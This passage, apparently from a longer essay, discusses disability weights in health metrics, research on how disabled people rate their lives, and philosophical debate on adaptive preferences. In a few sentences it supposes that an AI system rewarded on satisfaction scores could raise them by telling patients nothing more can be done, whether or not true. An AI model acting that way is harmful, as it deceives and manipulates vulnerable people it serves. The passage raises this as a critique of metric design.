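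The low weight for blindness suggests that many respondents understood the question this way. The reply is weaker for hearing loss, whose weight rose when the description mentioned social difficulties. Being cut off from conversation is bad for a person's welfare, but it is debatable whether it makes the person less healthy.

A second difficulty is the choice of respondents. Salomon and colleagues cite the argument that public opinion should count in a democracy when the results inform public policy. That is a good reason to ask the public what to value. But if the weights are meant to measure how much health a condition takes away, citizens have no special authority, and people who live with the condition know more about it. The researchers chose not to rely on those people, reasoning that they know less about other conditions and may have adapted to their own and so underestimate their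 loss.

Using death as one end of the scale causes another problem, because death takes away friendships, plans and everything else in a person's life as well as health. Someone has to judge how much illness is as bad as a death, and asking which of two living people is healthier cannot settle that.

This matters mainly when people use DALYs to decide what to do, rather than only to describe the world. In the GBD's own figures, a blind person's death at 40 counts for as many lost years of life as a sighted person's. Anand and Hanson argued in 1997 that the measure's proponents had failed to distinguish between measuring disease and allocating resources, which require different information, and that minimizing total DALYs would be inequitable.

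Charities that compare causes use DALYs in this way. Members of the effective altruism movement look for the ways of giving that do the most good, and they can use DALYs averted per dollar to compare, say, eye surgery with malaria prevention. For example, a charity might have to choose between preventing 100 people from being blind for 20 years each and saving ten children who will each live another 60 years in good health.

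Preventing blindness, weight 0.6: 100 × 20 × 0.6 = 1,200 DALYs

Preventing blindness, weight 0.187: 100 × 20 × 0.187 = 374 DALYs

Saving the children: 10 × 60 = 600 DALYs

Preventing blindness does twice as much good as saving the children under the old weight and less than two thirds as much under the new one, though blindness itself hasn't changed. If the weight fell because respondents were thinking only about health, the 374 DALYs leave out whatever else people lose with their sight, including jobs and independence. A donor who wants to improve welfare would have to add those losses back. Giving screen readers to blind people would correctly score zero on a measure of health, but that score would be absurd as an estimate of how much good the donation does.

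Some effective altruists make similar criticisms. *Health and happiness research topics*, a series of posts on the movement's forum, objects that QALYs and DALYs rely on poorly informed judgments by the public, overlook extreme suffering and are of little use for choosing between cause areas. The series favors a measure based on people's own reports of their wellbeing.

The philosopher Amanda Askell defends the underlying aim in *Utilitarians and disability activists* (2017). Utilitarians want to maximize welfare, so they object to a condition only to the extent that it reduces welfare, and Askell points out that some disabilities may not reduce it. A harmful condition lowers the welfare in a life, as a stubbed toe does, but neither makes the person less deserving of help. Askell concedes that utilitarians have often written carelessly about disability and should pay more attention to what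 disabled people report.

This defence works well for choosing between treatments, because people who are worse off often have the most to gain, but less well for choosing whom to save. If the ten children in the example were blind, an analyst who subtracted their years with blindness would credit the charity with 488 DALYs instead of 600. Askell answers that there are strong moral reasons never to discriminate on such grounds, except in extreme cases. But the DALY total does not include that norm, so a charity or an AI system that only minimizes the total will not follow it.

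## How disabled people rate their own lives

The GBD's researchers relied on the public partly because people who live with a condition may have adapted to it and so underestimate their loss. This worry reflects a repeated finding that many disabled people rate their lives as good, while others expect those lives to be bad. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) named this pattern in *The disability paradox*. They interviewed 153 disabled people about their quality of life, using a loose set of questions that let people explain their answers. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% rated their quality of life as good or excellent.

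People explained both good and poor ratings of their lives by whether they had a balance between body, mind and spirit, and whether they were on good terms with the people around them and with their surroundings. On this account, two people with the same spinal injury can reasonably give their lives opposite ratings if one has kept those relationships and the other has lost them.

The 54.3% figure shows that people with serious disabilities often have good lives, which many outsiders doubt. But nearly half of the interviewees did not call their lives good, and because all of the interviewees were disabled, the figure can't show whether good lives are as common among disabled people as among others.

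### What doctors expect

Doctors' views of disabled people's lives matter because doctors advise patients and sometimes decide who gets treatment. *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 714 American physicians in seven specialties, including family medicine, neurology and orthopaedic surgery, with a response rate of 61%. Asked how the overall quality of life of people with "significant disability" compares with that of people without disability, 82.4% answered "a little worse" or "a lot worse". The share was similar among physicians who had a significant disability themselves, or a family member with one (84.0%), and among the rest (81.7%).

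This result and the 54.3% could both be true, though they are often presented as contradictory, because someone's life can be good and still be a little worse than the average nondisabled person's. *Outcomes for disabled people in the UK* (2022), from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), gives average life satisfaction as 6.5 out of 10 for disabled people of working age and 7.6 for nondisabled people. A physician who ticked "a little worse" may have had a gap like that in mind. The headline figure combines those physicians with the ones who ticked "a lot worse".

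In an older comparison, reported in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999), 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) rated their quality of life as average or better, but only 17% of emergency staff expected that they would say the same in that condition. The campaign group Not Dead Yet compiled the figures to argue against assisted suicide, so it had a reason to choose striking ones. Still, differences in how the answers were worded are unlikely to account for a gap of 69 points.

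Iezzoni and colleagues call the idea of a disability paradox "somewhat outdated" because it assumes that nondisabled people have the authority to define a good life. This is a fair objection to the name, but the gap between how disabled people rate their own lives and how nondisabled people rate them still needs an explanation. That explanation determines which ratings a health system or an AI developer should trust.

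### Dialysis patients, asked forty times a week

Disabled people may overstate how good their lives are, perhaps because they don't want to seem like complainers to the people who care for them, or because they remember the good days best. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) tested this by having people report their mood as they felt it. The study compared 49 patients with kidney failure, who spent about three hours on a blood-filtering machine three times a week, with 49 healthy people matched to them by age, sex, race and education. Everyone carried a palmtop computer for a week. It beeped at random times, usually once in every 90 minutes of the day, and they rated their current mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). On average, people answered about 40 times.

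The researchers also asked the healthy group to estimate their mood if they were on dialysis, and the patients to estimate theirs if they had never been ill. This gives three estimates of how much dialysis lowers a person's mood:

| Source of the figures | Mood without kidney disease | Mood on dialysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers during the week | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Patients' own estimates | 1.16 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
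| Healthy people's estimates | 0.67 | −0.38 | 1.05 |

The measured difference of 0.13 in average mood between patients and healthy people could easily be due to chance, though the study would probably have detected a true difference of 0.23 or more. Healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by about eight times the measured difference. They predicted that their average mood on dialysis would be unpleasant, but the patients' average mood was pleasant. The patients were not denying their illness, since they rated their health far below the healthy group's.

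The patients also showed little sign of exaggeration. Looking back on the week, they recalled an average mood of 0.70, the same as the average they had recorded during it. The healthy group recalled an average of 0.60 but had recorded 0.83, so a small part of outsiders' pessimism may be a general tendency to underrate everyday moods.

Riis and colleagues attribute most of the gap to people failing to foresee that they would adapt. A competing explanation is that outsiders focus on the loss. Someone who imagines dialysis thinks of the needles and the diet, and forgets that friends, work and television will still be there. The two mistakes are hard to tell apart in practice, though Riis and colleagues cite earlier experiments that count against the second explanation.

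The table also shows that patients thought they would have been much happier without kidney disease, and happier than the healthy group actually was. So people who live with a condition can still misjudge what life without it would be like. The patients may also have been thinking of more than mood. Riis and colleagues acknowledge that people value meaning, achievement and identity too, and a week of mood reports would not show that someone had given up a career.

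### People who used to have the condition

*Misremembering colostomies?*, by Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, used the time trade-off to measure how people value life with a colostomy, an operation that makes an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. It surveyed 195 patients, of whom 100 had since had the operation reversed, and 567 members of the public. Current patients gave life with a colostomy much higher values than the public did. Their values were also much higher than those of former patients, who might seem to be the ideal judges because they had lived both with a colostomy and without one.

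The title suggests that former patients remember the experience as worse than it was. *Happily Hopeless*, by Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, raises another possibility. It followed colostomy patients for six months, starting a week after surgery. Patients with permanent colostomies adapted, while those who could expect a reversal did not. Former patients had the reversible kind, so some of them may be accurately remembering a time they spent waiting for the reversal. Their low values would then be a poor guide to life with a permanent colostomy.

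Patients sometimes rate a condition as worse than outsiders do. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that people with chronic pain gave pain lower values than people without it did. They had predicted this because pain has no clear outward sign, so others may underestimate it. *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer* reports the usual pattern for that disease, with the public giving lower values than survivors. But it cites an earlier comparison in which patients with bowel or breast cancer gave lower values than the public to the same descriptions. Raising every public weight by a fixed amount to correct for prejudice would therefore make the weights for some conditions less accurate.

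### How far satisfaction recovers

Comparing patients with healthy people cannot show what the patients were like before they fell ill. *Adaptation to disability*, a health policy blog post from The Incidental Economist, notes that most studies of adaptation lack this baseline. Panel surveys have it because they interview the same people year after year, and some become disabled between interviews.

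Two analyses of the same British and German panels came to different conclusions. The psychologist Richard Lucas followed 679 people in one panel for about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 in the other for shorter periods. Their life satisfaction fell by a moderate to large amount and recovered little. In *Beyond the hedonic treadmill*, Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) used such results to revise the theory that people soon return to their usual level of happiness whatever happens to them.

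Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, found a substantial recovery. They counted people as disabled if they were too disabled to work. Those who could still manage everyday activities such as dressing and climbing stairs were "moderately" disabled, and those who could not manage at least one of them were "severely" disabled. The core of their equation is:

life satisfaction = *a* × D + *b* × P + *c* × (D × P) + other factors

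D is 1 if the person is disabled this year and 0 if not, and P is the share of the previous three years that the person spent disabled. For someone newly disabled, P is 0 and the effect is *a*. For someone disabled throughout those three years, the effect is *a* + *b* + *c*. If the second number is closer to zero, people have adapted. On the survey's scale from 1 to 7, the results were:

| Statistical method and severity | Newly disabled | After three years |
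|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects, moderate | −0.41 | −0.20 |
| Fixed effects, severe | −0.60 | −0.41 |
| Random effects, moderate | −0.63 | −0.77 |
| Random effects, severe | −0.96 | −1.06 |

A fixed-effects model compares each person only with the same person in other years, while a random-effects model also uses differences between people. The fixed-effects model shows about half of the loss disappearing for moderate disability and a third for severe disability, but the random-effects model shows no recovery. Oswald and Powdthavee think this difference explains most of their disagreement with Lucas, whose methods were closer to random effects, though they admit they could not resolve it fully.

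Fixed effects, which compare each person with themselves over time, seem the better choice here. The people who became disabled were less satisfied beforehand, at about 4.8 against 5.3 for people without a disability, and comparing them with other people can make that earlier difference look like an effect of disability. The raw averages also suggest a partial recovery. Among 61 people with five consecutive years of answers, satisfaction fell from 4.8 to 3.7 in the year they became disabled and rose to 4.1 two years later. These averages are imprecise because the group is small.

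The results also depend on how the analysis defines disability. A wheelchair user with a job would not count as disabled, so the results describe people who were out of work, and some of the drop is probably due to losing a job. On the social model, an employer's refusal to adapt the job would account for part of that loss.

Newer studies mostly suggest that wellbeing recovers only partly, if at all. Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025), in *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, followed more than 3,500 older Europeans who had developed difficulty with at least one basic daily activity. People returned to their earlier wellbeing if the difficulty passed, but recovered much less if it lasted. In a doctoral thesis on British data from 2009 to 2018, Poole (2022) found that severity had the largest influence on how much wellbeing changed. He measured severity by the number of areas of life in which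 a person had substantial difficulties.

Adaptation also varies with personality. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (2011) followed 307 people who became disabled. After four years, the moderately agreeable were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied with their lives than the moderately disagreeable. An average rate of adaptation therefore hides a good deal of variation between people, apart from any due to the type of impairment.

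### Different scales and missing people

Partial adaptation would be less interesting if people were only changing how they use the rating scale. Oswald and Powdthavee imagine a disabled respondent thinking, "I guess I am a happy 7, bearing in mind that I am disabled". If the same person would have rated the same life a 5 before the injury, the survey has recorded a recovery that didn't happen.

Nobody has ruled this out, but several findings suggest that it isn't the main explanation. Riis and colleagues cite an experiment in which the gap between patients and others grew when the points on the scale were defined more clearly. If loose use of the scale caused the gap, clearer definitions should have narrowed it. Oswald and Powdthavee saw a similar recovery in a questionnaire about psychological distress. They also argue that people who had completely reset their standards would not still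 report lower satisfaction years later, as the severely disabled people in their sample did. This argument rules out only a complete reset, since people who had partly reset their standards would still report some loss of satisfaction.

*It must be awful for them* reports that raters' own health affects how sharply they distinguish between milder and more severe conditions. Since this applies to healthy raters too, anyone who treats the public's answers as the fixed standard, and patients' answers as the ones that have shifted, needs to defend that choice.

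The remaining explanation, that the least happy people never answer, has little support in either study. Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part in the dialysis study, but when Riis and colleagues gave a one-question survey to patients who had declined, those patients reported an average mood of 0.74, close to the participants' 0.70. Oswald and Powdthavee found that becoming disabled did not make people significantly more likely to drop out of the panel.

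These checks are reassuring about refusals, but they don't cover people whom researchers never approached. Riis and colleagues excluded 45 patients because they were blind, deaf or illiterate, had dementia, or did not speak English. Several of those are disabilities, so a well-known study of disability and happiness left out some of the most disabled patients in its clinics. It also missed patients who had died. Timing can bias the answers too. *QALYs*, a 2023 critique of the measure, points out that people in hospital or severe pain tend to skip a questionnaire or put it off until a better day. A survey of people with a disease that flares up, such as inflammatory bowel disease, will then mostly record their good weeks.

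Across the studies, real adaptation is the best-supported explanation for much of the gap, at least for conditions like kidney failure. The evidence is weakest for people who cannot easily answer surveys.

### Six QALYs or nine

If outsiders exaggerate how bad a condition is, the obvious remedy is to use disabled people's own ratings. Suppose the public gives a condition a weight of 0.6 and the people who have it give it 0.9. As in Oregon, the milder rating raises the value of saving lives and lowers the value of a cure:

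| | Public's weight, 0.6 | Disabled people's weight, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years of life saved | 10 × 0.6 = 6 QALYs | 10 × 0.9 = 9 QALYs |
| Ten years of cure | 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 QALYs | 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1 QALY |

Each column adds up to 10 whatever the weight, so changing the raters can only shift value between cures and life-saving treatment.

Using disabled people's weight instead of the public's can reverse funding decisions. For example, a funder with a ceiling of £30,000 per QALY might be considering a life-saving treatment that costs £250,000 and a cure that costs £100,000. Switching to disabled people's weight lowers the cost of the life-saving treatment from about £41,700 per QALY to about £27,800, which brings it under the ceiling. It also raises the cost of the cure from £25,000 per QALY to £100,000, which puts it over the ceiling.

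Patients' groups have reason to worry about both high and low health ratings. *Consideration of the limitations of cost-effectiveness analysis for severe-rare disease drugs*, a 2026 review, objects that when patients rate their health highly, a drug for their disease looks less valuable. The eye specialists who thought the GBD's weight for blindness too low raised the same objection. Disability advocates have the opposite complaint about the same number, because a low health rating reduces the value assigned to saving disabled people's lives.

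In practice, the public usually supplies the ratings. *A scoping review to create a framework*, which covered condition-specific questionnaires, counted 25 with weights from the public and 13 with weights from patients. Besides the democratic argument that the GBD's researchers cited, a health service can defend using the public's ratings by pointing out that taxpayers fund it and any of them might need it. But the dialysis evidence suggests that the public can be badly wrong about what living with a condition is like.

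Patients' own ratings seem the better guide for decisions about saving lives, because those decisions depend on how good the person's life will be, and healthy people's guesses are the least reliable evidence of that. For cures, it is less clear what a patient's own rating shows. The dialysis patients' mood was only 0.13 below the healthy group's, but they estimated that the disease had lowered it by 0.55. A patient might sincerely rate life with a condition at 0.9 and still badly want a cure. Whether that wish should count for more than the rating is an ethical question that better surveys would not settle.

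Developers of an AI system that maximizes QALYs would make the same choice when they picked a source of weights, perhaps without noticing. Generating the ratings with a language model would not avoid the choice, because its answers also come from somebody's opinions.

### What a wellbeing index can miss

Wellbeing indices built on life satisfaction use disabled people's own ratings of their lives instead of the public's guesses, but they still don't count disabled people's years equally. With the ONS averages, and death set at 0, ten more years of life come to 65 WELLBYs for a disabled person and 76 for a nondisabled person. The gap partly reflects how Britain treats disabled people. In the same ONS release, 53.5% of disabled people of working age had a job, against 81.6% of nondisabled people, and 15.1% of disabled adults in England felt lonely often or always, against 3.6% of nondisabled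 adults. Valuing saved lives by satisfaction would therefore make the results of exclusion a reason to save fewer disabled people.

The opposite problem arises when people get used to being excluded. Imagine two wheelchair users who cannot leave their flats because their buildings have no lift. One moved in last month and rates her life at 4. The other has been stuck for ten years, has built a life indoors and rates it at 6. If a lift would bring each of them to 7, the first lift would add 3 points a year to the index and the second would add 1. An AI system maximizing the total would give the second woman lower priority because she had learned to cope. Philosophers disagree about whether her contentment is good evidence of how well her life is going, but even someone who accepts her 6 at face value might think she has an equal claim to a lift.

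An index misses more deprivation the more completely people adapt, and adaptation to most lasting disabilities seems to be far from complete. *Factors associated with life satisfaction of Korean older adults with disabilities*, a 2026 study of people living alone, found that satisfaction varied with money troubles, work, contact with close friends and family, and whether people got the help they needed with daily tasks, so self-ratings do reflect such things. The wording of the question also matters. In Kohler and Vanhoutte's data, the onset of disability lowered life satisfaction by 0.11 standard deviations but worsened depression by 0.27, so an index with only the usual satisfaction question would have recorded less than half of the change.

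There is a real argument for taking adaptation into account. Riis and colleagues warn that policymakers who ignore it may spend money on conditions that people cope with well instead of conditions that cause lasting misery. They give the example of paraplegia and depression, whose relative priority might change if adaptation were counted. Ranking illnesses by how much they frighten healthy people does little to help someone with severe depression.

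But a satisfaction score is a risky objective for a system that can influence the people who give the scores. The Korean study also found that people who accepted their disability were more satisfied. Helping people accept their disability can be good care, and it is often cheaper than providing a personal assistant. A system rewarded only for the score would have no incentive to provide the assistant instead. In the colostomy results, patients with no prospect of reversal adapted better than those who had one, which suggests that a system could raise some patients' scores by telling them that nothing more could be done, whether or not that was true.

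One response is to measure circumstances as well as satisfaction. Carnegie UK's *Life in the UK 2025* (2025) asked 7,106 people 26 questions, scored four areas of life from 0 to 100 (social, economic, environmental and democratic), and compared the scores of different groups. An index like this can detect poverty even among people who say they are satisfied. But the overall score is the plain average of the four areas, so a ten-point fall in economic wellbeing cancels out a ten-point rise in democratic wellbeing. The total doesn't reflect whether disabled people would rather have more income or more democratic influence.

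## Whether contentment with disability is an adaptive preference

If a woman rates her life at 6 after ten years in a flat she cannot leave, a wellbeing index counts it as a 6. Many philosophers would hesitate to take her rating at face value, because people often lower their hopes to fit their options. If she stopped wanting to go out once she found that she couldn't, her contentment is weak evidence that staying in is good for her. Philosophers call a preference formed this way adaptive, and some writers have applied the idea to disabled people in general. On their view, a disabled person who rates her life as highly as other people rate theirs may only have scaled down her wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Murray, the creator of the DALY, as one such writer.

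A test for adaptive preferences should be able to handle two imaginary cases. In the first, a woman has used a wheelchair since a spinal injury 15 years ago. She has an adapted flat, a job and friends, says she is content, and would turn down a cure. In the second, a disabled woman has lived since she was 19 in an institution where staff decide when she eats and who may visit. She says she is happy there, but nobody has ever offered her a home of her own. The test should respect the wheelchair user's report without letting the resident's report excuse the way others have treated her.

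### From sour grapes to a list of capabilities

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, the social theorist who brought the fable into this debate in the 1980s, objected to how the fox changed its mind. Jessica Begon's *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* sets out his test: a preference is suspect if a person's options shrink and her wants adjust to them without her noticing. The fox would pass if it admitted that it couldn't reach the grapes and deliberately learned to like fruit it could reach.

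This test can get both women wrong. The wheelchair user may have drifted from climbing to painting without ever deciding to, which would make her love of painting suspect. The resident may have told herself years ago that she was never going to leave and had better learn to like the place, and her preference would pass because she formed it deliberately. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that people make many sensible adjustments without noticing. Most children who dream of being the world's best opera singer come to want a different career, and nobody distrusts that later choice.

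The philosopher Ben Colburn later proposed asking instead whether a person could accept the real cause of her preference as a reason for it. Begon's example is a woman who gave up on becoming a scientist because a sexist teacher had subtly undermined her. If she rejects his opinion of women, she can't accept its influence as a good reason for her choice. The wheelchair user passes this test easily, since she can say openly that she took up painting because she could no longer climb. But the resident may pass too. If she has come to believe that a home of her own is not for people like her, she will consider that a good reason to stay. Begon thinks long oppression can give someone a low opinion of herself that is consistent with all her other beliefs, so reflection would not change it.

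The economist Amartya Sen worried about how governments would use people's reports of their own health and satisfaction. In India in 1944, after the Bengal famine, only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, against 48.5% of widowers, although the widows were more often malnourished. Begon's earlier paper *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) discusses these figures. A government that went by satisfaction would give the men priority for health care because the women had learned to expect less. Sen's test, which is looser than Elster's, amounts to distrusting contentment that comes from getting used to deprivation and checking it against what people can do, such as eat properly.

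Nussbaum tests preferences against a list of central capabilities, the opportunities she thinks a flourishing life requires. A preference is suspect if limited options lead a person to want, or settle for, a life without something on the list, however carefully they have thought about it. She would therefore give weight to an unreflective wish for economic independence but not to a considered acceptance of physical abuse. Her example is a set of educational videos that made poor Indian women more aware of their options. She argues that people call the resulting change in preferences progress because of its direction, and would not do so if the videos had taught the women to hide at home all day.

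This test gives the right answer about the resident. Nussbaum's list includes living a life that one has thought about and in some way chosen, so the resident's satisfaction does not cancel her claim to a choice. For the wheelchair user, the answer depends on what "mobility" means. If it means walking, she has settled for a life without a central capability and her contentment is suspect, but if it means getting about, she has lost nothing on the list. Nussbaum's early lists included the use of all five senses, which implied that blind and deaf people could not flourish. Since about 2000 she has described the capabilities more broadly. Begon points out that the test also risks circularity, because people with reliable preferences are supposed to help settle the list, but their preferences count as reliable only if they already value what is on it.

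### Barnes's reply

Elizabeth Barnes is the best-known defender of the mere-difference view. The Blog of the APA's *How Disability Affects Well-being* (2025) contrasts her with Peter Singer, who has held that disabled people's lives are typically worse. Her book *The Minority Body* (2016) has a chapter on adaptive preferences, which Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo discuss in their review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She treats Sen and Nussbaum as sharing one test and regards it as the main threat to disabled people's testimony. Step by step, the argument she opposes is:

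1. A preference is adaptive, and so unreliable, if a person forms it because her options are limited and it is for something worse than the alternative.
2. Disability limits people's options.
3. Being disabled is worse than not being disabled.
4. Therefore, when disabled people say they are glad to be as they are, their preference is adaptive and their testimony is unreliable.

Barnes can accept the definition of an adaptive preference for the sake of argument, and also that disability closes off some options. But disabled people's testimony is supposed to help answer whether being disabled is worse. A critic who dismisses that testimony by assuming that being disabled is worse rules out the most direct evidence against the assumption. Barnes concludes that critics need independent evidence that disability is bad before they can set the testimony aside.

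She also argues that the same reasoning would discredit people whose word is now widely accepted. Applied to gay people in the 1950s, the four steps would imply that a gay man who said he was glad to be gay was showing an adaptive preference, because gay people had fewer options and common sense confidently held that being gay was worse than being straight. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, quotes Barnes making this comparison and a similar one with Europeans in the 1200s, who were probably also confident that being female was less good than being male.

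Barnes, in *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009), accepts that disability makes life harder, but distinguishes quality of life in particular respects from quality of life overall. Being gay has also made many people's lives harder in particular respects, for example by exposing them to stigma, but many of them find that it makes their lives better overall. Barnes quotes Rebecca Atkinson, a writer who was slowly going blind and felt inclined to refuse a possible cure. Atkinson wrote that her other senses grew as her sight failed. Harriet McBryde Johnson, a disability rights lawyer, described the pleasure of speeding through muggy streets in her power chair.

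Kazez (2016) quotes passages in which Barnes insists that many disabled people value disability itself, and don't merely like their lives in spite of it. Barnes says this is why they hold pride marches and create art about disability. If she is right, a critic can't accept their testimony but reinterpret it as general cheerfulness.

The circularity objection seems to defeat any blanket dismissal of disabled people's testimony, but the comparison with being gay is weaker. Most of the hardship of being gay comes from other people. Barnes rejects the social model partly because no amount of social awareness would fully relieve someone's chronic pain. The comparison therefore shows that hardship alone doesn't make a life worse overall, but not that every impairment resembles a sexual orientation. She accordingly concludes only that disability may be good, bad or indifferent for a person, "depending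 on what it is combined with", and she limits her claims to physical disability.

Barnes has also proposed tests of her own. In one, from 2009, she suggested trusting preferences about features that belong to the person, such as sex, sexuality or disability, and distrusting those that social wrongs produce. This works well for the two women, since the wheelchair user is content with her body, while the resident is content with a situation that others imposed on her. But Begon objects that many of disability's disadvantages come from society. If the wheelchair user had no job because no local office had a ramp, she would be content partly with her disability and partly with her exclusion, and the test would work only if someone asked her about each separately.

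By 2016, Barnes's test for an adaptive preference was a "clear disconnect" between the preference and the rest of a person's life, such as what makes her anxious or afraid. A battered wife who says she wants to stay but lives in fear would meet this test. But the test would miss a calm resident of an institution who has never imagined leaving, so it would give no grounds for criticizing the institution. Begon objects that it also misses women who have absorbed everyday sexism without distress.

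### A good life or an equally good one

Critics can accept that contented disabled people are right about their own lives and still deny that disability is neutral, because a good life might have been better without the disability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Avram Hiller's 2023 review of the research found strong evidence that most disabled people have good lives. But in most studies, disabled people rated their wellbeing somewhat lower than other people did, and people with certain disabilities rated theirs much lower. Hiller argues that prejudice does not explain the whole gap.

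Crawley's doctoral thesis, *Physical Disability and Well-Being*, argues that Barnes attacks an uncharitable version of the opposing view. He thinks the best version is a claim about probabilities that compares disabled with nondisabled people in a world without discrimination, and that testimony of the kind Barnes uses can't refute it. That seems right, because people who publish essays about enjoying their disabilities show that disability can be good for someone, but they aren't a random sample from which to estimate an average. Crawley bases his case on pain, shorter lives, ill health, the hardship of becoming disabled and the loss of valuable options. This is the kind of independent evidence Barnes asks for, though it applies to some disabilities far more than others.

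The loss of options is the most general of these grounds. The argument is that more options are usually better and disability reduces them, so disability tends to make people worse off even if they are content. For example, a wheelchair user who loves painting might have loved climbing more. Defenders of the mere-difference view reply that options are hard to count. A menu with water, two juices and three fizzy drinks has six options if each drink counts separately, but only two if the choice is between water and something sugary. Disability can also add options, and extra choice sometimes brings only regret.

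The philosophers Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman have a better reply. They argue that people can reach the main goods of life by many routes. A blind person can find beauty in music and a deaf person in painting, and most people have more routes than they will ever use. Jeff McMahan objects that someone with every disability at once would surely be badly off, even without discrimination, and infers that each disability must contribute to the harm. But that doesn't follow if people have more routes than they need. Suppose someone needs two of ten possible routes to a rich life. Losing one may not harm her at all, even though losing nine would leave her with too few.

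A person with fewer routes to wellbeing does have less to fall back on if she loses one. Someone who can enjoy both sunsets and symphonies is better protected against going deaf than someone who can enjoy only symphonies. Disabled people may also need more effort or luck to reach the same level of wellbeing. Critics can therefore plausibly argue that many disabilities make life slightly worse on average, but that is no reason to disbelieve a particular woman who says the routes she still has are enough.

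### Becoming disabled and being disabled

The most debated objection to the mere-difference view is that it would make causing disability permissible. If being disabled is no worse than not being disabled, making someone disabled seems no worse than curing them. Barnes (2014), in *Valuing Disability, Causing Disability*, argues that this doesn't follow, partly because becoming disabled brings difficulties that being disabled does not. A newly paralysed person has to learn new skills, reorganize her home and perhaps change her job, often while grieving for her old plans. Barnes calls these difficulties transition costs, and they can be severe even if the life that follows is as good as the old one.

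If someone drugs a man and leaves him in a foreign city with no way home, ten years later he may have a language, a family and a life that he prefers to his old one. The kidnapper still wronged him, but that doesn't imply that the city is bad. Barnes gives two further reasons against causing disability, neither of which implies that disability is bad. Causing it interferes with people without their consent, and it risks leaving them with a result they hate.

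The distinction also suggests that, in the partial recovery in life satisfaction that Oswald and Powdthavee found, the part of the loss that fades may be a cost of transition. The part that remains could be a slower transition, the effect of exclusion or a cost of being disabled, and their figures can't separate these. A cure can also bring transition costs by disrupting a settled life, which may be partly why some disabled people are reluctant to accept one.

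*Why Inflicting Disability is Wrong* agrees with Barnes that causing disability is wrong, but argues that her reasons, transition costs and the principle of non-interference, don't explain why in a number of cases. A newborn seems a hard case for transition costs, since it has no job, skills or plans to lose. Vuko Andrić and Joachim Wündisch argue in *Is it Bad to Be Disabled?* (2015) that Barnes fails to answer the objection that her view would make causing disability permissible.

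Barnes answers that if someone still feels that causing disability is wrong after setting aside interference, risk and transition costs, the feeling may come from already believing that disability is bad. If so, it can't independently support that belief. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu respond that philosophers routinely test a view by its implications in extreme cases, and that this intuition is evidence in its own right. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes objects that they misconstrue her view and overlook what is distinctive about the evidence in discussions of disability.

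Neither side can prove its point without relying on an intuition that the other distrusts. Healthy people were badly wrong in their predictions about mood on dialysis, which is some reason to be wary of nondisabled people's intuitions about disability, though a moral judgment about harming a baby differs from a prediction about mood. Kahane and Savulescu's argument concerns whether disability is harmful in general, so even if they are right, it would not show that the wheelchair user is wrong about her own life.

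### Separating welfare from fair treatment

Several philosophers have looked for a position between believing all reports of contentment and dismissing them. Sara Goering, in *‘You Say You’re Happy, but…’* (2008), recommends that bioethicists begin with a presumption in favour of believing disabled people. Campbell and Stramondo's *The Complicated Relationship of Disability and Well-Being* (2017) argues that most disabilities are neutral in themselves but that no simple generalization describes their effects on wellbeing. A disability changes what people do and how others treat them, so it usually affects a life greatly, for better or worse. Cerebral palsy, for instance, can be mild or severe, and its effects depend on a person's goals and circumstances.

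Stramondo (2021) applies this caution to testimony in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*. He argues that both of the usual accounts of adaptive preferences, one based on autonomy and the other on wellbeing, rule out blanket claims that disabled people's self-assessments are distorted. The wheelchair user's report therefore stands unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. But a rule against generalizing is not enough to assess the resident's report, because that requires a criterion that takes account of the institution.

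Serene Khader, who writes about women in poor countries, counts a preference as adaptive if it is incompatible with a person's basic wellbeing and she formed it under unjust conditions. She also expects such a preference to disappear when the person has better conditions or information. An oppressed woman's preference for pineapple over mango is not adaptive, because it is harmless. Nor is a free person's taste for dangerous sports, even though it may kill her, because she didn't form it under unjust conditions. By this test, a wheelchair user's contentment with her disability is not adaptive, because her life is compatible with basic wellbeing whatever discrimination she has met. The contentment of a disabled person living in an institution probably is adaptive, though an administrator could argue that she is warm, fed and safe. To answer that objection, Khader needs an account of basic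 wellbeing that includes more than warmth, food and safety.

An advantage of Khader's criterion is that the institution could test whether it applies, for example by offering the resident several months in a flat with good support. If she then did not want to return, her earlier contentment was adaptive. If she chose to return, we would have much better reason to believe the institution suits her. Until someone makes the offer, both her contentment and the critic's doubts rest largely on guesses about a life she has never tried.

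Begon thinks philosophers have confused whether a preference is a good guide to a person's wellbeing with whether it is a good guide to what she is owed. The Bengal widows may have been rational to put their children's meals before their own, because they cared more about the children or would later depend on them. Their preference could be a good guide to their interests in a terrible situation and still be no reason to give them less food. Begon calls a preference "justice adaptive" if it misleads about what people are owed and "well-being adaptive" if it misleads about what is good for them, and a preference can be either, both or neither.

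In *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, Begon identifies the first kind of adaptive preference by whether the person lacked a central capability when she formed it. Unlike Nussbaum, Begon doesn't require people to value the capability, only to have had a real chance to use it before rejecting it. A monk who gave up a comfortable life knew what he was giving up, unlike a woman who has never been allowed any money of her own.

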